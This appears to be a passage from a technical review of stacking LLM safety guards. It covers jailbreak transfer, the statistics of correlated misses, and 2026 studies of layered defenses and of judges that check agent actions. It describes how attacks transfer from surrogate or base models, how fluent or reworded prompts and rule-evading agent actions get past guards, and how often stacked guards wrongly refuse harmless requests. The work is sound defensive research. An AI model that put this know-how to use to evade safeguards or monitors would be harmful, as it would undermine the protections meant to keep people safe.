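An attacker could do the same to a commercial model without sending it any suspicious requests, which would make the attack harder to detect than the older method of training a substitute on the target's labels.

### Why the correlation reverses across families

*AnchorRep*, which uses similarity to design a defense, also reports results that seem to contradict this account. Its team built noise-like suffixes on 20 open models, tested each one on the other models, and compared the success rates with several measures of similarity. Within model families, the rank correlation between similarity and transfer was +0.91, where +1 means the two rankings of model pairs match exactly. Across families it was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to share fewer attacks. Three other similarity measures also gave negative correlations,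 from −0.30 to −0.69.

The most likely explanation is that some models are much easier to jailbreak than others. The correlations cover 13 models: six from the Mistral family, five that the team groups as a Llama family, Qwen, and Yi. The success rates below, in percent, are the team's transfer rates averaged over these groups, excluding attacks on the surrogate itself.

| Attack built on | Tried on the Mistral family | Tried on Llama family, Qwen or Yi |
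|---|---|---|
| Mistral family | 48 | 10 |
| Llama family, Qwen or Yi | 44 | 8 |

Changing the surrogate's group changes transfer by a few points, while changing the held-out model's group changes it by more than 35. Across families, similar pairs show lower transfer here because the models that resist suffixes happen to resemble each other. The Llama family closely resembles Qwen and Yi but hardly resembles the Mistral family. The similar pairs therefore consist of resistant models, and transfer between them averages about 8%. The dissimilar pairs each include a vulnerable Mistral model, and they average about 27%.

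The +0.91 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks for the same reason. Models in the Mistral family are almost identical on the similarity measure, and every pair of them shared more attacks than any pair within the other families. If the Mistral pairs also rank above those pairs in similarity, as the reported ranges suggest, this gap between families would produce a correlation of about +0.73 even if similarity made no difference within any family. The team also left out Hermes-2, a Mistral-family model on which suffixes from other models in the family worked only 11% to 18% of the time. Including it lowers the correlation to +0.78.

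Greater similarity between models therefore doesn't always mean a higher transfer rate. The link between similarity and transfer holds up better for the question Angell and colleagues asked. Their measure compares inputs on the same held-out model, so a model doesn't score highly just because every attack works on it. Their distillation experiment also kept the held-out model fixed.

Very close similarity seems to matter even for suffixes. Suffixes transferred between OpenChat and Starling, two Mistral-family models with nearly identical representations, 73% of the time in one direction and 78% in the other. Suffixes from the Llama family, Qwen and Yi worked on these two models about 44% of the time.

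### Guards with the same base or the same training data

Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should rely more on external guards, because attackers can exploit shared representations no matter how well a language model is trained to refuse. But many guards are retrained language models, and a developer might even use a guard to protect the same model it was made from.

Tan, Zhe and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether attacks built on a public model work on retrained versions of it. They retrained each of eight public chat models for five ordinary purposes, such as coding and mathematics, then attacked the retrained versions without any access to them. Suffixes built on the public base succeeded 22% of the time on average, compared with 13% for suffixes built jointly on a group of models without knowledge of the base. The base was the better surrogate in six of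 the eight cases. An attack the team designed for this situation succeeded between 63% and 89% of the time, depending on the base.

For models derived from Llama 2, a linear probe on the base model's activations could predict with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would work on a retrained version that was not used to train the probe. Retraining had apparently left much of the base model's internal structure in place.

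These were chat models, and retraining a model to judge text instead of answering it may change the model more. *Snare* also found that suffixes almost never worked after a model was slightly retrained, although the retrained copies resisted direct attacks as well. Still, anyone who can download a guard's base model has an advantage in attacking the guard.

Shared training data is a separate risk. Suppose a developer can buy one of two pairs of guards. The guards in the first pair have different names and safety data but come from the same public model. Those in the second pair come from different public models, but their makers used the same safety data.

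The two guards with a common base split text into the same tokens and began with the same representations. An attacker could use that base as a surrogate for both, so I expect attacks that work on one to work on the other, especially those using noise-like strings and odd encodings. This isn't certain, since later training made Hermes-2 much more resistant than related models.

Guards that share training data have probably learned the same accidental cues and have the same gaps. If the data contains few harmful requests written as school exercises, both guards may miss them. Attackers could find such a gap by rewording requests, without downloading anything. Among the 63 text classifiers trained on the same reviews or news items, about a third of the attacks transferred between quite different designs, which supports this worry. *AnchorRep* also cites Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), who trace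 both similarity and transfer to overlapping training data.

Even training guard models on separately collected data may not reduce transfer much if the datasets use the same definition of harm. In a 2013 experiment, networks trained on separate halves of a dataset of handwritten digits were still vulnerable to many of the same attacks when the changes to the images were large enough.

Neither a pair of guards with the same base model nor a pair with the same safety data is clearly safer. Sharing a base model is the bigger concern if the developer fears attackers who run automated searches, while sharing data is the bigger concern if it fears large numbers of people rewording requests. A proper test would need four guards, one for each combination of two base models and two sets of safety data. Researchers could build attacks on one guard and compare how often they fool the guard that shares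 only its base model and the guard that shares only its data.

### If guards grow more alike

Building a stack's guards on different base models will protect it less if all language models are becoming alike. Angell and colleagues take their similarity measure from Huh and colleagues (2024), who proposed the "platonic representation hypothesis" that models trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same internal representation of the world. If so, two companies could build guards independently and still end up with similar representations. Angell and colleagues found that similarity predicts shared jailbreaks better among larger models, but this doesn't show that models are converging.

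Similar representations also don't necessarily lead to similar mistakes, and better guards could share a larger fraction of their misses while missing less overall. The two guards in the earlier example each miss 10% of harmful inputs and jointly miss 3%. If their successors each missed 1% and jointly missed 0.8%, the overlap would grow from 30% of each guard's misses to 80%, but the stack would let through only 0.8% of harmful inputs instead of 3%. Multiplying the individual miss rates underestimates the joint miss rate by a factor of three for the old pair and would underestimate it by a factor of 80 for the new one.

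## Independent, correlated and coincident failure

A low transfer rate does not establish premise 3, that the guards' misses are independent. In the earlier example, two guards each missed 10% of harmful prompts, and the second missed 30% of what got past the first. The pair therefore missed 3% of harmful prompts, three times the 1% expected if their misses were independent. At the same transfer rate, this error grows as the guards get better. If each guard missed only one prompt in 1,000, the pair would miss 300 times as many as expected under independence.

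Misses can also be independent when transfer is high. If two guards each miss 60% of harmful prompts independently, the second misses 60% of the prompts the first misses. Premise 2 is false for this pair, but multiplying their miss rates still gives the correct joint miss rate of 36%.

Transfer experiments alone can't test premise 3, because researchers usually keep only the inputs that get past the surrogate guard. To find out whether the surrogate's misses and the target guard's misses are related, they also need to know how often the target misses prompts that the surrogate catches.

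### The joint miss rate of two guards

Suppose both guards read the same harmful prompts, and their miss rates are p₁ and p₂. Then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + phi · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) ).

Phi is the ordinary correlation between the two guards' misses, with each miss scored as 1 and each catch as 0. It is 0 if the misses are independent, 1 if the guards miss exactly the same prompts, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of a correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the usual argument for stacking assumes that phi is 0.

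The table shows what happens to 1,000 harmful prompts when each guard misses 10% of them.

| Phi | Both miss | Only one misses | Both catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0 | 200 | 800 |
| 0 | 10 | 180 | 810 |
| 0.4 | 46 | 108 | 846 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 900 |

A seemingly moderate phi of 0.4 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 4.6%. The second guard then stops more than half of the attacks that the first lets through, rather than the nine tenths the developer expected.

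Phi can reach 1 only if both guards have the same miss rate, because two guards can't jointly miss more prompts than the better one misses alone. If p₁ is the smaller rate,

largest possible phi = √( p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) ).

For guards that miss 1% and 10% of attacks, the ceiling on phi is 0.30. At that value, the worse guard misses everything the better one misses, so it adds no protection. Two guards that each miss 10% can also have a phi of 0.30, but they jointly miss only 3.7%, and each stops most of what gets past the other. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) therefore reports phi both on its own and as a share of its ceiling, in a study of safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run.

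### Misses that coincide without a shared flaw

Guards that share a base model or training data may share weaknesses, but guards that share neither can still miss the same prompts, because some prompts are harder to classify than others. Almost any guard will flag a blunt request for help with a burglary, but many might miss the same request written as an exam question for locksmiths.

Suppose 90% of harmful prompts are easy and each guard misses 1% of them, while 10% are hard and each guard misses 91% of those. Each guard then misses 10% overall. Suppose also that the guards are independent on any given prompt, so that once we know how hard a prompt is, one guard's verdict tells us nothing about the other's. They still jointly miss

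0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 8.3%,

and phi is 0.81. When one guard misses a prompt, the prompt is probably a hard one, so the other guard will probably miss it too.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved the general result for computer programs. Engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and accepting the majority's answer. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs such teams might write that fail on input x. For two programs drawn at random,

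P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var the variance. The first term is what independence predicts. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it can't be negative. Programs drawn this way therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought that unlikely in most applications.

Assuming independence is unsafe even when the programs are highly reliable. In one of their examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Because some inputs are harder than others, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs.

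Ten guards like the two above would jointly miss 3.9% of harmful prompts, whereas ten independent guards with the same miss rates would miss one in ten billion. Nearly all the prompts that the first two guards miss are hard, and each further guard catches only about 9% of the hard prompts that reach it.

The theorem describes averages over many random draws, so a particular pair can do better. Eckhardt and Lee note that two given programs may fail on entirely different inputs. The theorem also assumes a fixed mix of inputs, but an attacker chooses what to send. An attacker who sends only hard prompts gets past both guards in the example 83% of the time, even though phi is 0 on those prompts because they are all equally hard. A value of phi therefore describes two guards on a particular set of prompts, and Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always reporting which attacker produced the prompts.

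### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption directly. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The programs had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million new random tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests.

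Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than predicted. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the pairs show that programs can fail together far more often than independence predicts, even when transfer is low. One Virginia program failed on 2,297 tests, and one Irvine program failed on only 14% of those. The Irvine program failed 936 times in total, so independence predicts about two shared failures. There were 325, although phi for this pair is only 0.22. Another Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and the same Irvine program failed on all of those tests too. Phi for this second pair is 0.59, the highest value their failure rates allow.

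About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as 0. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task had caused the most trouble. That fits the idea that the same parts were hard for many of them, though the experiment didn't measure difficulty separately.

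The experiment covered one short program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of the technique attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had never claimed that extra versions were useless. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that systems using the majority answer of three of the 27 versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some of these trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

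Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that the subject is topical again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program.

### Choosing guards that find different things difficult

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from one population, so the same inputs were hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if teams deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and

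P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if each tends to fail where the other does well. If it is negative, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose guard A is weak on requests framed as fiction, and guard B is weak on requests full of technical jargon. Each kind makes up 10% of harmful prompts, and the two don't overlap. Each guard misses 91% of the prompts it is weak on and 1% of all others, so each still misses 10% overall. Only 0.19% of harmful prompts get past both guards, about a fifth of the 1% that independence predicts.

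Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming such a negative covariance in a real project. The covariance was positive in the data from the 27 programs. It was negative in another experiment, where researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. A weaker conclusion, which is easier to use, is that two programs built by different methods fail together less often than two built by the same method, other things being equal. With five programs and three methods, the best choice is to spread the methods as evenly as possible.

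A correlated second guard can still lower the joint miss rate more than an independent one if it misses fewer prompts on its own. If a developer's first guard misses 10% of harmful prompts, adding a second that also misses 10%, with a phi of 0.4 between their misses, lowers the joint miss rate to 4.6%. Adding an independent guard that misses 60% lowers it only to 6%.

### Requests, prompts and the assembled stack

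A harmful request can take the form of many different prompts, so "these two guards fail together" can mean several things. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities:

- Request overlap is how far separate attacks get the same harmful requests past each guard. The attacker may word a request differently for each one.
- Prompt overlap is how often both guards miss the same prompt, word for word. The joint-miss formula and premise 3 are about this quantity.
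- Stack success is the attack success rate of someone attacking the assembled stack.

Suppose a filter blocks odd-looking text and a guard blocks text with a harmful meaning. An attacker has 100 harmful requests. For 80 of them, a fluent version gets past the filter and a scrambled version gets past the guard, so request overlap is as high as it can be. But the guard blocks all the fluent versions and the filter blocks all the scrambled ones, so prompt overlap on these 160 prompts is zero.

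Suppose two guards are nearly identical, and an attacker runs a short search against each that depends largely on luck. The search happens to succeed on requests 1 to 50 against one guard and on requests 51 to 100 against the other. The experiment finds no overlap in requests, even though every successful prompt gets past both guards.

Neither quantity determines stack success. In the example of the filter and the guard, the attacker never looked for a prompt that would pass both. A fluent, innocent-sounding third wording might pass both for most of the 80 requests or for none of them, and we can't determine which from the separate attacks. Layers can also affect each other. If one layer rewrites the prompt, the next layer receives different text from what the researchers tested it on. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work mixed up two of these quantities by describing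 defenses as failing "on the same inputs" when the inputs were different.

### How many layers a stack is worth

A joint miss rate of 4.6% doesn't show at a glance how far two guards are from independent. Yang therefore converts it into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent guards that would produce the same joint miss rate, if each had the geometric mean of the real guards' miss rates:

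n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the guards' miss rates, which for two guards is √(p₁p₂). Two guards that each miss 10% and jointly miss 4.6% count as ln(0.046)/ln(0.1), or about 1.3 layers. They would count as 2 layers if their misses were independent and 1 if they missed exactly the same prompts. The ten guards with shared difficulty count as only 1.4 layers. Guards A and B, which have different blind spots, count as 2.7 layers, more than the actual number of guards.

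The lowest possible value is 1 only when all guards have the same miss rate. The joint miss rate can't exceed that of the best guard, so in general

n ≥ ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g).

For guards that miss 1% and 10%, the floor is 1.33, almost the same as the 1.34 for the two equal guards with a phi of 0.4. However, the second equal guard more than halved the misses, whereas the worse guard in the unequal pair adds nothing at the floor. Yang reports the floor next to each result and also rescales n so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence. On that scale, the equal pair scores 0.34 and the unequal pair scores 0.

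The measure also doesn't reflect how good the guards are. Two independent guards that each miss half of all harmful prompts count as two full layers, yet together they let through 25%. The pair that counts as 1.3 layers lets through 4.6%. If a test finds no joint misses, n can't be calculated, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The test then gives only a lower bound on n, which is weak if the set of prompts was small.

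### Why overlapping false refusals help

Overlap has the opposite effect on false refusals, as the earlier example of three guards showed, because a single guard is enough to refuse a harmless request. If two guards have false refusal rates f₁ and f₂, the pair refuses

f₁ + f₂ − (share of harmless requests that both refuse).

If two guards each refuse 10% of harmless requests and either can block a request, together they refuse 19% when their refusals are independent and 15.4% when the refusals have a phi coefficient of 0.4. Ideally, the two guards would refuse the same harmless requests but miss different harmful ones.

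Some harmless requests, such as a novelist's question about poisons, look much more suspicious than others, so even guards from unrelated developers will tend to refuse the same ones. Because of this overlap, a stack of guards refuses fewer harmless requests than it would if their errors were independent, but only if the guards don't affect each other. In the stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled, interactions between the layers caused enough new refusals to cancel this reduction.

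## Measured overlap of misses in stacks of LLM safeguards

Premise 3 of the stacking argument is that guards miss harmful inputs independently. Two studies from 2026 tested this on stacks of real safeguards. One attacked each safeguard separately and then the assembled stack. The other ran a fixed set of cases through rules and language models acting as judges. Their results seem to conflict, largely because the studies measured different things.

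### Seven safeguards around one model

*Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) reported that all fifteen pairs of safeguards that could be measured tended to fail together, with phi correlations between 0.30 and 0.75. The experiment was flawed because the automated attacks on different safeguards used the same random numbers. Attacks on two safeguards that never blocked anything therefore ran identically, which made the two look almost perfectly correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed corrected this in a revised version by giving each attack its own random numbers, and they repeated the experiment three times.

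The stack protects Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model that is easy to jailbreak. Five of the seven safeguards can block a prompt: a filter for improbable text, a test for unusual tokens, two probes that read Vicuna's activations at an early and a middle layer, and a guard model with 8 billion parameters. The other two change how Vicuna answers. A "priming prompt" encourages it to refuse, and an "aggregator" has it answer several slightly altered copies of the prompt, then returns a refusal or an answer, whichever was more common.

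For each of 100 harmful requests and each safeguard, one attack searched automatically for a fluent prompt that would pass the safeguard and get a harmful answer from Vicuna. In a second attack, a language model rewrote its prompt after reading the reply, with about a thirtieth as many tries. The table gives the attacks' success rates and the share of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered, all in percent.

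| Safeguards in place | First attack | Second attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 22 | 8 |
| Improbable-text filter | 72 | 24 | 8 |
| Unusual-token test | 74 | 24 | 8 |
| Early probe | 75 | 21 | 15 |
| Middle probe | 73 | 21 | 26 |
| Priming prompt | 75 | 7 | 39 |
| Aggregator | 65 | 19 | 20 |
| Guard model | 3 | 19 | 26 |
| All except the guard model | 57 | – | 82 |
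| All seven | 2 | – | 83 |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the first attack. The aggregator added a little, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. Some of these five do stop other attacks. The improbable-text filter blocked every prompt with a noise-like suffix but none of the fluent prompts. The middle probe blocked 89% of undisguised harmful requests but also none of the fluent prompts.

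### Attacking the model with no safeguards

If the same requests get past two safeguards, the safeguards may share a weakness, or the requests may be easy. To measure how much correlation arises without safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the first attack on the unprotected Vicuna three times and compared which requests succeeded. The average phi between runs was 0.62.

Among the fifteen pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model, phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Only five pairs exceeded 0.62, the largest by 0.026, while the control's three estimates differed by as much as 0.094. The experiment therefore can't show that any two of these safeguards fail together more than two attacks on the bare model succeed together.

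Phi was only 0.01 to 0.11 for pairs that include the guard model, but such low values don't necessarily mean that the misses were nearly independent. The guard missed 3% of attacks and the improbable-text filter missed 72%. With rates that far apart, phi can't exceed about 0.11, which is the value measured for this pair. Nearly every request that got past the guard must also have got past the filter, so the filter added almost nothing.

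Most of the correlation comes from some requests being easier than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed held constant how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average phi across the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. Under a second estimation method, difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation. It explained less in other tests, 48% under the second attack and 34% when the team repeated the experiment on Llama 2, which refuses much more readily.

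Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected a different explanation, that the safeguards fail together because they all protect the same model. Their results can be explained without it but don't rule it out. Testing it would require changing the model while keeping the safeguards the same.

### The same prompts through every layer

The phi values so far describe request overlap. To measure prompt overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from one repeat of the experiment, 100 from the search against each safeguard and 100 from the search against the bare model. They then tried all 800 against every safeguard.

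With the guard model excluded, prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time against the safeguard they were built for and 69.5% of the time against the others. These similar rates are weak evidence of transfer because four of the seven safeguards blocked almost nothing. The improbable-text filter and the early probe blocked none of the 800 prompts, the unusual-token test blocked 7, and the middle probe blocked 30. Vicuna therefore answered nearly all the prompts exactly as it would have without these four safeguards.

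The filter and the early probe have a phi of 1 with each other for the same reason, and each also has a phi of 1 with the unprotected model. Neither safeguard reacted to a single prompt, but a developer who saw only the first number might conclude that two very different mechanisms share every blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend always including the unprotected model in such a comparison.

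Only the guard model's results provide much evidence about premise 2. The guard blocked 786 of the 800 prompts, and prompts built against the other safeguards got a harmful answer past it at most 2% of the time. Transfer to a strong guard was therefore rare in this experiment, as premise 2 predicts. But even prompts built against the guard itself succeeded only 3% of the time.

The number of blocked prompts can also overstate how much a safeguard adds. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because Llama 2 would have refused most of those prompts anyway.

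### Attacking the assembled stack

All seven safeguards together let through 7 of 300 attacks, compared with 9 of 300 for the guard model alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the guard, the other six let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed also assembled four pairs of the weaker safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member.

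The stack of six weaker safeguards did worse than separate attacks on them had suggested. In the separate attacks, all six failed on the same request in 47% of cases, but the success rate against the stack was ten points higher. The four pairs showed gaps of 7 to 9 points in the same direction. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a stack's strength can't be worked out from separate tests, and they attribute the gap to interactions between the layers.

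Luck in the search is a simpler explanation that could account for much of the gap. A single attack on the unprotected Vicuna succeeds on 74% of requests. With a phi of 0.62 between runs, two separate runs would both succeed on only about 67%. The method would therefore predict 67% for a stack of two safeguards that do nothing, instead of the correct 74%. This seven-point error is about as large as the gaps for the four pairs. Whether or not luck explains those gaps, the method makes a stack look safer than it is.

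Multiplying the six success rates gives a much worse estimate of about 14%, a quarter of what the stack actually let through. The estimate is low partly because it counts Vicuna's own refusals six times.

The first version of the study found the opposite pattern. Its attack produced no prompt that passed all six weaker safeguards together, although results from the separate attacks implied a 19% success rate. The revision changed both the blocking thresholds and the random numbers, so it's hard to say which change reversed the result. A developer who adjusts a stack's thresholds can't assume that earlier results will still hold.

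### The price in false refusals

The guard model alone refused 26% of the harmless requests, and the full stack refused 83%. But the full stack lowered attack success only from 3% to 2%, and that difference may not be real.

At least one of the seven safeguards refused 60% of the harmless requests when each was tested alone. If their refusals had been independent, the figure would have been 81%, so the overlap should have meant fewer harmless requests refused. But the assembled stack refused 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the priming prompt and the aggregator, which both change how Vicuna answers, together cause refusals that neither causes by itself.

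Ordinary users would probably see far fewer refusals, because the harmless requests were written as counterparts to the harmful ones and many of them look suspicious. The stack refused 398 of 400 requests in another collection of harmless requests that sound harmful.

### How much depends on the attack, the model and the grader

The first attack got past the guard model 3% of the time, but the second got past it 19% of the time. The second attack succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguards, so the guard seemed to make little difference against it, though the two figures come from separate searches and don't measure the guard's effect exactly. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard recognised the first attack's prompts as jailbreaks, while the second attack rewrote the request itself until it looked harmless. Counting both attacks, 64 of 300 attempts got past the guard.

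The priming prompt showed the reverse pattern. It did nothing against the first attack, but the second attack succeeded only 7% of the time with it in place. A developer who tested only with the first attack would have kept the guard and dropped the priming prompt. These results are some evidence for combining safeguards with different weaknesses, though the team didn't report how the stack performs against the second attack.

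On Llama 2, the first attack succeeded 15% of the time without safeguards and never in 300 attempts against the full stack. With so few successes, the control's three estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too widely to be of any use for comparing pairs. The stack also refused every harmless request, though Llama 2 refused half of them even without safeguards. The six weaker safeguards let through 6% of attacks, compared with 1% predicted from the separate tests. Phi seems to be measurable mainly for weak safeguards, although developers most need to know it for strong ones.

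The automatic graders add further uncertainty. One of the study's authors labelled 618 answers, mostly ones that were difficult for the main grader, and classified 494 as harmful, compared with 402 for the graders. Using the human labels raised the success rates by up to 6 points. An error of this size can't explain the difference between 3% and 74%, but it makes small differences among the other safeguards hard to trust.

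### Rules and judges for an agent's actions

Yang studied five safeguards for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools, such as by running commands on a computer. Each safeguard checks an action before the agent carries it out. One is a list of 174 rules that match patterns in the action's text. The other four are judges, ordinary chat models that read the action and decide whether to allow it. The judges are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. All five safeguards checked the same 1,119 actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough that a safeguard should block them. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the safeguards.

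Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions (10.5%). If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 6 actions (1.1%), but both missed 29 (5.2%). The rules missed more than either judge (13.4%). Yet only 7 actions (1.3%) were missed by both the rules and Opus, about as many as expected if their misses were independent. Adding the rules to Opus would therefore have helped much more than adding Haiku.

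A safeguard could also send an action to a person for review. The figures above count this as a catch, which makes sense only if someone reviews the action. The table counts it as a miss. The table's last column converts the joint misses into Yang's equivalent independent layers.

| Stack | Dangerous actions missed by all, of 560 | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 1.22 |
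| Opus and Haiku | 35 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 1.44 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

The rules plus one judge did better on this measure than all four judges together. Median phi was 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.01 for the rules paired with a judge.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang later paired GPT-5.5 with a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the pair was worth 1.26 layers, about the same as two Claude models. Yang cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that when two models from different vendors are both wrong, they usually give the same wrong answer. Yang also cites *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which makes a similar point about panels of language models that grade other models' output.

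As with the jailbreak stack, the judges' misses overlap partly because some cases are harder than others. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' extra joint misses, depending on which other safeguards Yang used to measure it and on how reviews counted. Yang also found that disguised commands, such as encoded ones, fooled two judges at once less often than other dangerous actions did, though the numbers were small.

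### How independent the rules really are

The near-zero phi for the rules was calculated on three collections of actions combined, which may hide some overlap. When Yang controlled for the collection, the odds that the rules missed an action were between 1.7 and 4 times as high if the judge had also missed it, but none of these four results was statistically significant. Yang also tested whether the misses were close enough to independent, and the rules failed the test with every judge. The study therefore leaves open whether the rules and the judges miss actions independently.

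The rules also had an advantage on two of the three collections, because the developers had tuned them on one and added rules after finding gaps with the other. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in those two collections, but 53% in the third, which covers cloud services and other areas they weren't written for.

Yang then tested the rules and judges on 558 risky commands collected by another team. The rules missed 431 of them, and the judges missed 336 to 407 each. On these commands, each pairing of the rules with a judge was only about halfway from complete overlap of misses to independence. Even if its misses were fully independent, a layer that misses more than three quarters of dangerous actions would stop less than a quarter of what gets past the other layer.

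### What a further layer adds

A safeguard's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to a stack. For each possible group of three judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that the group missed and a new safeguard caught, then added up the counts for the four groups. With reviews counted as misses, the rules and a typical fourth judge had nearly the same miss rate on their own, 13.9% and 13.3%, but the rules caught 86 of the missed actions and the fourth judge caught 22.

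Adding rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. On the collection where the new rules helped most, all four judges had already caught every newly blocked action. A crude list of 50 patterns that missed 86% of dangerous actions still added 9 catches. These are single examples, but they show that a developer can improve one layer without making the stack any safer.

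Miss rates also depend on whether sending an action for review counts as catching it. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review, far more than any other safeguard. Its miss rate was 1.4% if reviews count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. When Yang added GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges, it appeared to catch 21 more actions, but it had only sent 8 of those for review. Counting reviews as misses reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time because counting them as catches had made GPT-5.5 look better. A developer without human reviewers should count reviews as misses unless the system automatically blocks actions sent for review.

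### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Yang found that overlap depends heavily on the type of safeguard, while Alotaibi and Ahmed couldn't distinguish any pair from the control. But Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack contained only one LLM guard, so they couldn't test Yang's main finding, that two LLM guards miss many of the same cases. Yang also counted only the safeguards' verdicts, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed counted an attack as successful only if Vicuna gave a harmful answer, so their results for every pair depend partly on Vicuna's behavior.

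Yang notes that the judges' correlations are similar to the 0.30 to 0.75 range in the first version of the other study. The similarity is weak support, because that version had flawed random numbers, and the revision showed that attacks on a model with no safeguards can produce a phi of 0.62.

The biggest difference is whether the attacker adapts to the safeguard. Yang's rules and Alotaibi and Ahmed's improbable-text filter both check the surface of a text, which can be valuable against inputs not designed to evade them. The filter stopped every noise-like suffix but became useless once the attacker searched for fluent prompts. Yang acknowledges that someone who knows the rules could write an action that matches none of them. The rules and Opus together would then miss 10.5%, the same as Opus alone, instead of 1.3%, and possibly more if the rewriting also confused Opus.

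Together, the studies support combining different kinds of safeguards against harmful inputs that weren't designed to get past the stack, but they give little reason to expect the same benefit against an attacker who can get around the weaker layer.

### When the prompts are new

Premise 1, that each guard misses few harmful inputs, also looks weaker when prompts are unfamiliar. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them new and the rest from public collections. The table gives the percentage of prompts that five of the guards classified correctly.

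| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 |

Qwen3Guard did best of the guards on public prompts but ranked only in the middle on new ones. It may have seen some of the public prompts in training, or the new ones may be harder. Many of the new prompts present a request as business or research. Some of the examples Young prints look harmless, such as a question about which security measures protect against manipulation, and a guard that allows such a question hasn't clearly made a mistake.

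The public set also contains about 500 harmless prompts, while the new set has only 10. This exaggerates the fall for guards that allow almost everything. Based on the published totals, Llama Guard 3 8B caught roughly 22% of the public harmful prompts and 19% of the new ones, so it performed about equally poorly on both. Qwen3Guard's catch rate did fall, from about 90% of harmful prompts to about a third.

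Granite Guardian 3.2 5B seems to hold up best, but its result is hard to interpret. It blocked half of all harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%. Young counted the rest as errors because the software could not read a verdict in the guard's output. In about a ninth of its responses, the guard began answering the prompt instead of classifying it. As with Yang's reviews, this guard's safety depends on what the surrounding system does when it gets no clear verdict.

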